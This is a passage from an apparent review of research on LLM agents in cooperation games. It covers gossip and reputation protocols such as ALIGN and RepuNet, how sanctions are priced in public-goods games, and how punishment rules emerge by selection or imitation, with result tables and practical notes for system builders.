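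The two versions differed only in their prompts. One described rounds that continue indefinitely, and the other described a game of exactly 36 rounds. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's rate of helping fell from 100 percent in the open-ended version to 0 in the 36-round version. The equilibrium hint also changed. In the 36-round version, it instructed agents to reason backward from the last round, which favors refusing. Zhu and colleagues tested removing the hint only in open-ended games, so the hint may explain some of the drop.

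The prompt also gave the discount factor as a number, and changing it provides a sharper test of the theory. Nobody should help when it is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, but helping can be worthwhile at 0.5 and 0.99.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4 | 36 | 69 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52 | 65 | 73 |
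| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behaved roughly as predicted. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at 0.1, where helping loses points even if everyone reciprocates. None of the tested values is near the threshold of 0.2, so the test can't show whether a model computes it or just treats 0.1 as low and 0.5 as high.

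### Replacing words with a binary signal

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the wording of gossip matters by letting recipients send only a 1 or a 0. They ran one version in which the signals had no defined meaning and another in which all agents knew that 1 was positive and 0 was negative.

| Model | Words | Undefined 1 or 0 | Defined 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 82 | 100 |
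| o4-mini | 98 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 19 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 87 | 100 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 10 | 81 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 26 | 47 |

The average over the eight models falls from 86 percent with words to 43 percent with undefined signals. The justifications explain the drop. With undefined signals, o4-mini reasoned that it couldn't count on anyone to reward a 1, so helping would bring no return. That is, it expected the equilibrium in which donors ignore the log.

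Defining the signals brings the average back up to 77 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace words. Four models did worse with the signals, but the other four did at least as well, and the gaps for the weaker models are not much larger than their standard errors. Most of the drop came from leaving the signals undefined, which a builder can fix by adding a one-sentence definition.

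Language models have an advantage here over agents that learn only from rewards, because they already know what praise and criticism mean. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a reward-only agent to join a group with an established rule of judgment, using signals that had no meaning to it at the start. A message affected its sender only by changing the reputations that later donors consulted. Standard training methods did not capture this long chain of effects, and the agent ended up acting the same way toward everyone. A new method that calculated the effects step by step reached 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. A language model can skip learning what the signals mean, but it may also bring human habits of judgment that the builder did not choose.

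### RepuNet, where agents choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents also decide whether to gossip, whom to tell and whom to deal with again. Each agent keeps a peer-reputation for every other agent it has met or heard about. It also keeps a self-reputation, its estimate of how others see it, which should alert it when its standing is at risk. Each reputation combines a description in words with a score from −1 to 1. The language model produces both from the agent's memories, without a fixed formula.

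After an encounter, an agent updates its reputations and decides whether to keep a link to its partner. If it wants to gossip, it picks one listener from its contacts. The listener summarizes the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering the speaker's reputation and how much earlier gossip proved unconvincing. It then updates the reputation of the agent the gossip was about and may cut its link to that agent. Gossip cannot create a link, since links form only after a direct encounter.

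The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini in three games, with five runs of each:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.
- In an energy-saving program, agents decide whether to accept some inconvenience so that the community uses less power.
- In an investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, the investor's money doubles, and the trustee keeps to the agreement or breaks it.

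The table gives the percentage of cooperative outcomes in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

In prisoner's dilemma games with other models, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10 to 95 percent for Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and ostracized exploiters by cutting links to them, without any central decision to do so.

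Gossip contributed only 2 to 4 percentage points in RepuNet, whereas ALIGN depends on it entirely. The matching rules probably explain the difference. Agents in RepuNet can return to partners that treated them well, so they can rely mostly on their own experience. In ALIGN, an agent's experience with one partner doesn't help it judge the next. *CoopEval* likewise found that letting the same agents meet repeatedly sustained cooperation better than reputation did. A builder who can let agents keep the same partners may need little gossip.

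The content of the gossip may also have limited its effect. In the energy-saving game, a sentiment classifier rated about 90 percent of gossip as positive, and the agents that others discussed most had the best reputations. Gossip like this helps agents find good partners but seldom warns them about free-riders.

### Does RepuNet depend on altruists?

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruistic agents. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, ten of the 20 agents are described as altruistic and cooperative. The other ten are described as self-interested and often maximizing their own gains "even at the expense of others". The other two games have a similar division.

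The altruists cannot account for the whole result, because the comparison groups contained the same ten altruists and cooperation there still fell to between 9 and 19 percent. If all agents played the prisoner's dilemma equally often, a cooperation rate of 93 percent also means that the self-interested half cooperated at least 86 percent of the time. The 86 percent estimate would be too high if isolated exploiters played fewer games.

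The objection does hold for how cooperation begins. Altruists give the other agents someone worth linking to in the first rounds, and Ren and colleagues did not test a group without altruists. ALIGN is therefore the closer test for agents that work for competing firms, although its prompts gave the agents a different kind of help.

### Who should speak

ALIGN requires a message from every recipient, while RepuNet lets agents decide whether to gossip. Requiring a message is the simpler way to get reports from witnesses who have no stake in the matter, because they never have to decide whether speaking is worth the effort. A missing report then indicates a fault in the system, whereas with optional gossip it could mean that nothing happened, that the witness did not care or that it did not want to make an enemy.

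If gossip has to be optional, agents need some reward for it. Maryland Today's *Can't Stand Gossip?* presents an evolutionary model in which individuals who care about their reputations protect them by cooperating with gossipers. Agents known for reporting on others could therefore receive better treatment. They could also use that reputation to extort favors, so requiring reports is safer where the builder controls the protocol.

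Neither arrangement ensures that reports are true. A recipient is an interested party, so a bystander who saw the encounter would often be a better witness. Where agents work through shared software, the builder can attach the system's record of the act to the message, so that the witness supplies only the judgment.

### Who should hear

Messages reach everyone in ALIGN but only one listener in RepuNet. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) compared different ranges directly, using agents that learn from rewards and have no language. Ten agents gathered apples, which stopped growing back in any area the group picked bare. Agents could also use a beam to remove one another from play temporarily. They formed opinions from what they saw and, depending on the version of the experiment, shared them with nobody, with nearby agents or with the whole group.

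Agents ended up collecting about 50 apples each without reputations and more than 110 with them, at every sharing range. When agents shared reputations with the whole group, they collected the most apples and aimed the beam most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but the apples were distributed least equally. This may be because an agent known to everyone as bad is repeatedly excluded and has little chance to recover. Local sharing kept most of the gain without making the distribution less equal.

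In a simpler dilemma with groups of five that changed every round, agents cooperated about 95 percent of the time at every range, because they soon observed most of the others directly. Wu also made a good reputation part of each agent's reward, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models. Even so, the trade-off is a reason not to make verdicts public until agents have a way to repair a bad reputation.

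Public gossip also becomes unworkable in a large group if every prompt includes the entire log, as in ALIGN. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the log elsewhere and retrieving only messages about the current partner. Shorter histories may even help, since reputation worked better in *CoopEval* when agents saw less of the past.

### Words or scores

A useful gossip message could combine a verdict from a short defined list with one or two sentences of explanation. It could also include the act and the recipient's standing at that moment. Agents can act on the verdict without interpreting the explanation, and software can count the verdicts. The explanation can cover what the list leaves out, such as a refusal caused by a crash.

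The definition of each verdict should include its consequence. For instance, "bad" could mean that others should refuse an agent's requests until it has helped someone in good standing. In the binary test, agents knew only that 0 was negative, and several models still refused requests much of the time. If the definition includes the expected response, a donor can see why a good verdict is valuable, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

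### What to tell agents about the end

Many real tasks end at a known time, and most of the tested models stopped helping when they knew which round would be last. Telling agents that a finite task was endless kept them helping for 36 rounds, but this relies on them not noticing that it is false. It also makes the system's instructions untrustworthy.

One honest alternative is to carry reputations over from one task to the next, so that conduct at the end of a task still has consequences. The other applies when the number of encounters is truly uncertain. If each encounter is followed by another with probability p, then p replaces γ in the condition for helping. A 90 percent chance of continuing is far above the 0.2 threshold.

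Models may not respond to p as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, reputation worked better when the chance of another round was lower, the opposite of what the formula implies. Before deployment, a builder should therefore test the same group of agents with the exact wording they will be given about the end of the interaction, and examine their behavior in the final rounds separately.

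## Pricing punishment in a public-goods game

In the donation game, an agent can penalize a free-rider by refusing its next request, which also saves the agent the cost of helping. In a public-goods game, every member gets an equal share of the pool, so an agent that withholds its contribution to hurt a free-rider hurts everyone else too. Singling out one member requires a separate penalty, which someone has to pay for.

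Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set each penalty to cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3 tokens, as in several of the human experiments. They tested nine model configurations between January and March 2025.

### A round of the game

The game follows the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which players choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Here, seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group see one another's contributions and can then spend a second endowment of 20 tokens on punishments or rewards. All agents see what the others did and earned in recent rounds.

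Agents cannot talk, and the program reshuffles their identifiers every round. An agent can therefore punish a member for what it has just done, but cannot track that member across rounds or take revenge on a particular punisher. The prompts contain the rules and a request for a decision with reasons, but no instruction to cooperate.

### How much punishment deters a free-rider

Suppose all seven agents have joined the sanctioning group and six of them contribute 20 tokens. If the seventh also contributes 20, it ends the round with 52 tokens, 32 from the pool and 20 from its unspent second endowment. If it contributes nothing, it keeps the 20 tokens but its share of the pool falls by 32/7, or about 4.6, so it ends with about 67.4 tokens, a gain of 15.4.

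Five punishment tokens take away 15, which leaves the free-rider with 52.4, still slightly more than it would have earned by contributing. Six tokens take away 18 and leave it with 49.4. The threat therefore works if each of the other six agents spends one token. If one of them abstains, free-riding is again more profitable than contributing, and the abstainer has one more token than each agent that punished.

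The free-rider may not know who will punish it. If it tries to maximize its average payoff, it is deterred when it expects more than 5.14 punishment tokens. Six potential punishers are enough if each is at least 86 percent likely to spend a token.

An agent that withholds d tokens from a group of n gains d × (1 − m/n), where m is the multiplier. To deter it, the number of punishment tokens times the loss per token must exceed that gain. Withholding 10 tokens from a group of seven gains 7.7, so three punishment tokens are enough. The table gives the figures for an agent that withholds all 20.

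| Members of the group | Gain from contributing nothing | Punishment tokens needed | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 15.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 7 | 19 |

A larger group needs only slightly more total punishment to deter a free-rider, and it has many more members who can punish. In a group of 20, twelve members could abstain and one token from each of the others would still be enough. But each member also has more reason to think its own token will make no difference.

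A member that is alone in its group faces no dilemma, because it gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes. One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14 and expected 52 tokens from contributing everything while alone. Contributions from groups of one should therefore not count as cooperation.

### When punishment pays for itself

A single agent could supply all six tokens needed for punishment from its second endowment. If the free-rider then contributed fully, the punisher would receive 4.6 more tokens in each later round and recover its six tokens after two rounds. An agent that added only the sixth token would recover it after one round. Punishing in the last round earns the punisher nothing because there are no later rounds.

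The calculation is different for the group, because each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while each contributed token creates only 0.6. Each punishment token must therefore lead to about 6.7 tokens of extra contributions, now or later, for the group to break even. Stopping one complete free-rider destroys 24 tokens and restores 12 per round, so the group is ahead from the third round on. If the threat of punishment works without being carried out, the group loses no tokens.

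If each punishment token took away four tokens instead of three, four punishment tokens would be enough. Two of the six punishers could then abstain, and a full penalty would destroy 20 tokens instead of 24. But each token aimed at the wrong agent would do more harm, so a strong penalty is a good choice only if agents punish the right members.

The break-even figure also depends on the multiplier. When the multiplier is below 1, contributions destroy value and punishing free-riders can only make things worse. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), for example, a fixed rule to contribute fully and punish non-contributors was tuned for a multiplier of 1.5 and became the worst of three options at 0.75.

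### What the models did

The table gives averages over all rounds, except for the human share in the sanctioning group, which is for the final rounds. The human figures come from the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| | Mean contribution (of 20) | In the sanctioning group (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0.50 |
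| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 0.60 |

The labels after o3-mini show how long it was set to reason. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini (high) only once each because of their cost. The four chat models contributed more than the reasoning models, though whether reasoning is the cause is disputed. The chat models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while o1-mini did so in 69 percent of its decisions.

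Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards in this game only move tokens from one member to another, so the group's total stays the same. Giving everyone the same reward, which one Llama agent proposed after a run of full contributions, does not encourage contributions either.

Rewards could deter free-riding if members withheld them from free-riders. An agent that expected 16 reward tokens for contributing would lose them by free-riding and gain only 15.4. But members would have to hand out rewards every round, and each could earn more by keeping its tokens. The threat of punishment, by contrast, costs them no tokens as long as everybody contributes.

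Punishment also tends to protect whatever level of contribution the agents regard as normal. In one run with o3-mini (medium), all seven agents joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens in every round. They never punished anyone, because nobody deviated from 10. Each earned 46 tokens per round, 6 fewer than if they had all contributed everything.

### Did the threat cause the contributions?

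The agents chose their own groups, and the study had no version in which no agent could punish. A model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join the sanctioning group. Llama's agents, for example, might have contributed just as much without sanctions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the price of punishment and the multiplier for two models. The second column shows the total number of tokens that punishers would have to spend to deter one complete free-rider in a group of seven.

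| Version | Cost of deterrence | Llama contribution | o1-mini contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 token takes away 1 | 16 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 tokens take away 3 | 18 | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 6 | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 5 | 18.8 | 1.4 |

Neither Llama nor o1-mini appeared to base its contributions on the price of punishment. Llama contributed the same amount even when deterrence cost three times as much. The o1-mini model contributed least when the multiplier was highest, although both contributing and deterrence were cheapest then, and it joined the sanctioning group in only 12 percent of those cases. Each row except the standard version is a single run, so small differences mean little.

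### Punishment and leaving the group

One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and ended the round with about −10.7. If it spent nothing on sanctions, the others must have used at least 15 punishment tokens on it, when three would have been enough to make contributing 20 the better choice. In the second round the agent moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing there. In the sixth round it still cited its one bad experience as a reason to stay away.

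When an agent who contributes less than average leaves, each remaining member gets more from the pool, because they no longer share it with that agent. If six agents contribute 20 tokens each and the seventh contributes 10, every member gets 29.7 tokens. After the seventh leaves, each of the others gets 32.

The punished agent, however, has learned to avoid punishment by leaving rather than by contributing. In a group without sanctions, it is sure of at least 40 tokens if it contributes nothing, so it will return only if it expects to earn more under sanctions. In a deployed system, the builder has to decide whether agents can leave and whether those that leave also lose access to the shared resource.

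### Auditing the cost

The published averages allow a rough check of how much punishment cost each group, but the calculation depends on who received the second endowment. Agents in both groups must have received it, because the study's sample records show an agent in the group without sanctions with 20 tokens from the second stage, and the study lists the payoff from universal free-riding as 40. This conflicts with the study's description of the rules, which gives the endowment to members of the sanctioning group. The human experiment also gave it to both groups, since members of the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 tokens in the last round and earned 41.9, which is 40 + 0.6 × 3.2.

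In an alternative version of the instructions, phrased as a story about a community project, agents read that members of the sanctioning group would receive extra tokens and could keep any they did not spend. The instructions did not mention that the other group would get them too. An agent could therefore have chosen the sanctioning group in the first round just for the tokens.

Since everyone receives both endowments and rewards cancel out, the average payoff per round should be:

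40 + 0.6 × mean contribution − 4 × punishment tokens spent per agent

The next table compares the reported payoff with what each model would have earned without punishment. The last column shows the amount of punishment that would explain the difference.

| Model | Payoff without punishment | Reported payoff | Implied punishment tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.04 |
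| o3-mini (low) | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 45.5 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini | 43.2 | 39.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 46.6 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 48.9 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 47.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |

GPT-4o earned the most, although three other models contributed more. Its earnings match what the formula gives with almost no punishment. Llama contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o, which was worth 3 tokens per agent, but it lost 4.4 to punishment and so earned less. In the single run with o3-mini (high), contributions added 7.5 tokens per agent and punishment removed 10.6, so its agents earned 36.95 per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The o1-mini agents also averaged slightly less than 40.

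The implied amounts are estimates, and some of the published numbers are inconsistent. For o3-mini (medium), 15 rounds at 41.47 tokens come to 622, but the reported total is 643.8. Using that total would lower its implied punishment to 0.9 tokens. For Llama, 1.1 punishment tokens at 0.06 punishments per reward would imply about 18 reward tokens per agent, close to the limit of 20. That is possible, but only a record of each transfer could confirm it.

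### Switching punishment on and off

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, tests punishment directly by comparing the same public-goods game with and without it. Teo ran the game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In the punishment condition, each agent could assign up to 10 points to every other member after seeing the contributions. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. Deterring a complete free-rider takes five points.

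Teo measured targeting as a slope, the change in punishment received for each additional token contributed. A positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
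| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Punishment lowered the models' final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, it raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Part of the difference arises because, without punishment, people had almost stopped contributing by the final round and the models had not. Punishment does not always raise human contributions, which fell slightly in Athens and Riyadh.

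The slopes suggest why contributing more might not have increased an agent's payoff. In a group of four, an agent loses 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes. If contributing one more token also brings 0.62 more punishment points, as with the 1.5B model, the agent loses another 1.9 tokens. To make contributing worthwhile, punishment has to fall by at least 0.2 points per token contributed. Only the 32B model's slope, −0.25, meets this condition, and its agents still did not contribute more.

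The prompts may explain this. The instructions Teo printed for choosing a contribution do not mention a punishment stage. If the punishment condition used the same text, agents could discover the penalties only by noticing that they had earned less than expected, and until then the threat of punishment could not deter them.

The prompts also limit what the study can show about revenge. Teo found almost no correlation (−0.13 to 0.12) between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next. But the prompt for assigning points listed only the current round's contributions, so an agent had no record of being punished when it could have retaliated.

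Teo infers from the first-round slopes that some models punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, before any provocation. This fits the 1.5B and 14B models but not the 7B model, which punished low contributors at first but high contributors over the game as a whole. Teo treats the targeting results as secondary and in need of replication, because they also changed substantially with the wording.

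### Wording and unreadable answers

Teo repeated the test with four names for the same penalty. The table gives the final contribution for each.

| Name of the penalty | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 11.08 | 12.57 | 10.70 | 7.98 |
| Deduction | 10.79 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Fee | 9.78 | 16.03 | 7.73 | 5.49 |
| Points | 9.34 | 13.07 | 5.92 | 5.87 |

The word "punishment" produced the highest contributions of any name at three of the four model sizes. Teo concludes that the drop in contributions under punishment comes from the economic cost of the sanction, not the harshness of the word. That is probably right about harshness, but the wording still mattered. Contributions differed by 1.7 to 4.8 tokens between the best and worst names, while punishment itself changed them by at most 2.3. With the word "fee", the 7B model contributed slightly more than it had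 without punishment. A builder who tests one wording can't assume that another will give the same result.

The software that read the agents' answers recorded zero punishment whenever it could not extract a number, so the reported amounts are minimums. Teo expects this to leave the slopes and correlations largely unaffected, but false zeros that occur at random would pull both toward zero. If some models produced unreadable answers more often than others, the comparison between model sizes would also be less reliable.

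### Do other models respond better?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested punishment on a wider range of small open-weight models, with the same group size, multiplier and price. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 percent of the endowment. Agents typically spent 2.5 points each per round on punishment. At that rate, punishment destroys 10 points per agent, almost as much as the 12 that full cooperation can create.

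The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models). Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf infers that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Falling contributions could also cause the punishment, since they give agents more free-riders to punish. Testing which explanation is right requires following individual agents from one round to the next.

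Average payoffs can also fall when contributions rise. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let groups of four different models exchange short messages in a ten-round game with punishment. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to agents that signaled cooperation and were then exploited and punished. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0. In a group of four, this multiplier returns each contributed token to its owner in full, so free-riding gains nothing.

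All these tests let every member punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which tested larger commercial models in June 2026, gave that power only to one manager in each group of five. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, with each token again removing three from the target, and another 10 on rewards. A member who contributes nothing gains 13.6 tokens, so deterring one free-rider takes five tokens and the budget covers two. The manager pays those five tokens from its own earnings and cannot leave the punishing to someone else, but it gets back 6.4 in the next round if the free-rider starts contributing everything.

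Grok 3 cooperated in 16 percent of decisions without a manager and in 100 percent with one, but only the groups with a manager could talk. In a separate test by Seyedin and colleagues, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation rate from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen Plus reached 62 percent with communication alone and between 56 and 76 percent with a manager. The manager therefore added much less than Grok's increase from 16 to 100 percent suggests. Any contribution above zero also counted as cooperation, so a group could reach 100 percent if each member gave 1 token.

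### What a builder should log

Total punishment and average contributions are not enough to tell whether a penalty works. For each use of it, the log should record:

- the round, the number of members in the group and the exact wording of the penalty
- the punisher, the target and how much each had contributed
- the cost to the punisher and the loss to the target
- the punisher's stated reason, its raw answer and whether the software could read it
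- what the target contributed in the following rounds, and whether it left the group

The builder can then calculate the slope of punishment against contributions. In a group of seven with a multiplier of 1.6 and a price of 1 for 3, punishment has to fall by at least 0.26 tokens for each additional token contributed. If the slope is flatter than that, agents still do better by contributing less. If it is positive, agents who contribute more are punished more, which discourages contributing.

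To judge what the punishment achieved, the builder should compare punished agents with unpunished agents that contributed equally little, because agents that contribute unusually little in one round may contribute more in the next even without punishment. In the same game, punishment should raise contributions by at least 6.7 tokens for each token spent on punishing.

Some of the effect of punishment comes from the threat alone, so a record of punishments won't capture it. To measure it, the builder has to run the same agents with the penalty disabled and everything else unchanged, including the ability to talk, and compare average earnings after all penalties. The runs should be as long as the real task, because a penalty that takes three rounds to raise net earnings will lower them in a task that ends after two.

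## Letting punishment rules arise by selection, imitation or vote

Besides setting a price for punishment, a builder can specify in every prompt whom agents should punish and for what, or let the group acquire its own rule. Experimenters have tried passing on the strategies of the richest agents, letting agents copy better-off neighbors, holding votes, and using a search program outside the group to test many sets of rules. These processes can produce different rules because selection keeps whatever makes an agent richer than its rivals, a vote passes what most members accept, and a search finds whatever raises the score its designer chose.

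### Selection across generations

Vallinder and Hughes published the earliest of these tests in December 2024, using models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents on the same model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions of those strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

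Gifts compound in this game, so a slightly more generous group can end up far richer. If every donor always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation in three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and GPT-4o's groups grew poorer in all five runs.

The Claude agents could penalize a stingy recipient by giving it less. Under one tenth-generation strategy, a donor gave 69 percent of its units if all three past donations it could see were 50 percent, but 33 percent if the recipient had last given only 10 percent. In separate runs, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

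| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average final wealth with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | much lower |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to earn more. But the five runs contained about 7,200 encounters, counting both games that each generation played, so Claude's agents punished about four times. If the option helped them, it must have worked mainly as a threat, perhaps because the prompt warned that others might punish them too. Chance could also explain the higher earnings. Without punishment, the two Claude runs that failed started with average gifts of 44 and 47 percent, and the three that succeeded started between 50 and 54 percent, so one or two luckier starts could have raised the average.

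Gemini's result shows a limit of this kind of selection. The six richest agents survive no matter how poor the whole group is, so selection doesn't directly remove a habit that makes everyone poorer. If an agent spends 1 unit to destroy 2 of a rival's units, it gains 1 on that rival and falls 1 behind each of the other ten. For selection to favor rules that are good for the group, whole groups would have to compete, as the two communities did in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

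The new agents' rewriting could also have produced the trends. In the best Claude run, the new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points to this weakness and adds a neutral condition without selection for comparison. A builder can do the same by choosing survivors at random in some groups. If the same punishment rule appears in those groups, selection did not produce it.

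### Strategies assigned in the prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, skipped the invention of rules and gave each agent a strategy. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in groups of four and split the bill, so ordering the premium meal instead of the budget one was a way to free-ride. The four strategies come from a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

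- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes anyone who orders premium.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish free-riders or other non-punishers.
- A reluctant cooperator orders premium until someone punishes it, and budget from then on.

After each meal, an agent compared its total payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and adopted the other's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the other agent's lead in points. The agent switched half the time when their payoffs were equal and 95 percent of the time when the other agent led by 3 points.

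The table shows which strategies prevailed after ten meals, with one simulation per cell.

| Fine and cost stated in the prompt | Two of eight start as reluctant cooperators | Three of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | reluctant cooperators | reluctant cooperators |
| Fine of 3, cost of 1 | punishers and moralists | moralists |
| Fine of 6, cost of 1 | moralists | punishers and moralists |

A group with one agent of each type shows why the size of the fine matters. At the first meal, the moralist and the cooperator-punisher both punish the reluctant cooperator. The moralist also punishes the easy-going cooperator for not punishing, and the cooperator-punisher for not punishing the easy-going cooperator. With a fine of 3, the moralist and the easy-going cooperator each lose 3 points, the cooperator-punisher loses 4 and the reluctant cooperator loses 6. With a fine of 6, the moralist still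 loses 3, but the easy-going cooperator loses 6, the cooperator-punisher 7 and the reluctant cooperator 12. Without stated numbers, the model had to set the penalty of a scolding itself, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that it set the penalty too low to outweigh the better meal.

The model carried out its assigned strategies without error, and a fixed formula controlled the copying. The study therefore shows that a model can follow a punishing rule, but not that agents would invent one or choose to copy it. Once nobody orders premium, moralists and punishers earn the same and swap strategies at random. This probably explains why the larger fine led to a single strategy in one mix but not in the other. The spread of reluctant cooperators is also an imperfect measure of free-riding, since they should keep ordering the budget meal after one punishment.

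Stating how much the punisher and the target would each lose, in any prompt that mentions a penalty, is an easy precaution that the study still supports.

### Imitation when agents don't know the payoffs

In most of these games, agents read the payoff formula in the prompt and may recognize a textbook problem. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) withholds the formula. Its agents fish a shared lake without knowing how effort turns into fish or how fast the stock regrows. They know only how much they must eat, and that they die if their total payoff falls below zero.

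Each round, an agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 after seeing the others' efforts and total payoffs. It may then name one villager to punish, and the prompt includes the fine and the cost of punishing. Finally, every agent revises its personal strategy, proposes a community policy and votes on the proposals. The winning policy appears in the next round's prompts. The policy doesn't formally define a violation, so each agent judges who has broken it.

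Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested the game on simple programmed agents that copy richer ones by a formula like the one in the restaurant study. When they switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner. Fines make heavy fishers poorer, so fewer agents copy them. Without fines, the heaviest fishers are the richest until the lake is empty, so others copy them. None of the tests with language models compared groups with and without punishment.

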